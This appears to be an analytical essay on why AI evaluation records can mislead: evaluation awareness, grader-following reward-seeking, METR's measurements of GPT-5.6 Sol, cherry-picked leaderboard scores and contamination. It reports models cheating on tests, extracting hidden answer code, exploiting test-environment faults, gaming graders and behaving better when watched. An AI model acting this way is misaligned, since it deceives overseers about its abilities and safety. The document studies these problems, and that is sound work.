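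Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its Claude models, suppressing the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company found "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview and calls the effect "not enormous". For Opus 4.7, AllThings.How reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully explained why by the time of release.

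These results have two plausible explanations. Claude may behave better in tests because it recognises them, in which case its record overstates how well it will behave in real use. Anthropic also suggests that checking whether a request is a test may help the model to spot attempts at misuse. If so, the model would make the same check in real use, and the test record would be fair. Suppressing the same patterns during replays of real misuse attempts could help to decide between these explanations, since the record is fair only if the model also uses this defence against real attempts.

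The size of the effect is also uncertain because the suppression is incomplete. In Opus 4.6, it reduced the model's statements about being in a test more than its unstated awareness. A stronger intervention might reveal a larger change, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* warns that strong steering can damage a model's general performance, which would make the result harder to interpret.

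For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, with "only modest behavioral effects". thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model mentioned evaluations more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos by one measure but less often in Anthropic's Petri tests, a result Anthropic believed was wrong.

A real effect on behaviour can also be irrelevant to a particular forecast. Digital Applied (2026), describing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments that were easy to exploit. In those episodes, the model did not change its code but did change how it presented its work, for example by adding hedges. This would not affect a forecast of how often the code passes its tests, but it might affect a forecast of how honestly the model describes its work.

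A change in evaluation awareness is not enough to identify a model's motive. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. The paper also reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test.

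### Following the grader against the developer

A model doesn't have to think it is in a test for its record to mislead. It only has to care what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this:

1. Write realistic documents stating that the model's grader rewards one feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.
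2. Write a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses the compact form.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The measure needs both copies because a model might switch to compact loops after inferring that users wanted them, or because the documents brought them to mind.

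The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow across checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed close to zero. The researchers then instilled beliefs about honesty and, in one test, had the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The model's belief about which behaviour the grader rewarded had little effect on how likely the early checkpoint was to keep its promise, but a large effect for the late checkpoint.

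They checked the measure on models with known habits. Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its graders, which raised its gap on compact loops from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had picked up the habit less strongly from the same kind of training.

These controlled results come from o3 checkpoints that had received no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaved. But they show that ordinary capability training can make a model's good behavior depend on what it thinks earns a reward. Such a model's honesty score poorly predicts how honest it will be in any setting where it expects a different reward or no grading at all.

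### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

A model's cheating on a test is easier to observe than its awareness of being tested. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

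METR normally marks such runs as failures, but it also calculated the 50% time horizon in two other ways. The last three columns below show how each result affects a trend. The first uses only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. The other two use an invented record of ten models released two months apart, with horizons that double every four months and reach 11.3 hours for the last model. Only the last model's horizon changes between rows.

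| Cheating runs | Horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time, two models | Doubling time, ten models | Ten-model forecast a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 106 days | 4.0 months | 90 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 46 days | 3.1 months | 310 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Under 33 days | Under 2.7 months | Over 760 hours |

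With two models, the scoring rule determines almost the whole trend. Growth over a year would be 11-fold under the first rule and more than 2,000-fold under the last. With ten models the effect is smaller, but the forecasts for a year later still differ by a factor of more than eight. Cheating by the newest model distorts the forecast most, because the last point has the most influence on an extrapolated line.

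Chance adds to the uncertainty. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon ran up to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's starts at 5 hours under METR's usual rule. The intervals overlap, so these two results alone don't show that the horizon grew. METR also enlarged its task suite between the two measurements.

The right scoring rule depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A manager who needs software written within the rules should count cheating as failure, because she can't use the result. A government worried about what the model could do if it tried has a harder problem, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with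 skill at exploiting the test.

Whichever rule METR chooses will apply only to the cheating it detects. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. AllThings.How reports that in Anthropic's tests, an instruction against cheating lowered Opus 4.7's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%. A new prompt could therefore cause a break in the record even if the model's ability hasn't changed.

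METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that METR's usual rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on its scores on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a forecaster who accepts the judgement can't count it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

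### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can also improve a model's record without changing how the model behaves. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous replies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

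Publishing only the best of several results overstates performance, even if every version is equally good. Suppose a vendor tests 27 versions of the refund agent on 500 requests each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. Each result has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the highest of the 27 is on average about two standard errors above the true rate, so the vendor would typically report about 83.6%. An ordinary 95% interval around that figure runs from about 80.4% to 86.8%, which excludes the true rate.

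LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it invites every company to submit more models, and that one company's decision to run more tests does not make the process unfair to another. That addresses the complaint about unequal access, but a score is still biased if the company picked the version because it scored best. The bias matters less if the versions really differ, because the company may then be releasing a better model. It also shrinks gradually after release, as new votes dilute the lucky ones. The manager can avoid most of the bias by asking how many versions the vendor tried and testing the chosen one on fresh requests.

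### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data, can raise a score even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from public software problems, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because contamination raises the score while faulty tests lower it, nobody can work out the right correction from the score alone.

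If a model solves 60% of new problems but remembers the answers to a tenth of the benchmark, its score will be

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%

The extra 4 points won't carry over to new work. If later models have seen more of the benchmark than earlier ones, some of the improvement in the record will also come from memorization.

The effect can be much smaller than this. In a later edition of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic corrected the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, after flagging 11 problems for leaked answers or unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran those problems, the model still solved 8, and its overall score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction covers only the problems Anthropic identified, so other leaks may remain.

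### How well the remedies work

Writing new questions in the usual exam format and keeping them private prevents contamination, where a model remembers the answers. It does little to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 identified private tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. It also does not stop a model from looking for the answer key during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

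The evidence that systems don't recognize a test as a test is strongest for tests drawn from real use, because replays brought all three of Williams and colleagues' measures close to their rates in real conversations. But a replay can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this, but that still wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a tool or ability absent from the old conversations.

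Records of real use have a related weakness, because a model may behave well only where it thinks someone is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working for a customer with sensitive data, which might infer that its actions are less likely to be logged. Explicit reasoning of this general kind, called metagaming, still seems rare in real use. After manual review, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

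Outside evaluators address a different problem, that developers control which results appear. Their independence depends on the terms of access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

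Outside evaluators can still find important problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a fault in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The company ran most of the evaluations in the card itself, so the outside work only supplemented its record.

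Access to a model's reasoning and to records of internal incidents gives outsiders more evidence than test scores alone. METR had both for GPT-5.6 Sol and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a conventional pre-release test can determine whether they have, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
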